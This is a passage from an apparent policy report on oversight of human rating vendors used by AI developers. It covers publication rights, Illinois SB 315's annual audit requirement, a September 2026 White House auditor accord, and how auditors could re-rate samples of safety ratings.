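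A rating vendor's client usually decides whether anyone else sees the report. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its ratings could give the vendor the right to publish its methods and results, except for confidential details, without the developer's approval. The vendor would still have a reason to please a regular customer, but the developer could no longer stop it from publishing a bad result.

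### Whether audit rules reach rating vendors

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The requirement doesn't seem to apply directly to rating vendors, because a company that only supplies ratings to such a developer isn't itself a frontier developer.

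The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Applause, Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI are not among them, though Scale's part-owner Meta is. The six companies will also hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

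An auditor could still examine a vendor's work indirectly. If a developer cites human ratings as evidence that a model is safe, the auditor could ask for the individual ratings and have specialists re-rate a sample of them. Whether auditors will do this under the accord may depend on its minimum standards for companies' internal controls, which are due by January 31, 2027.
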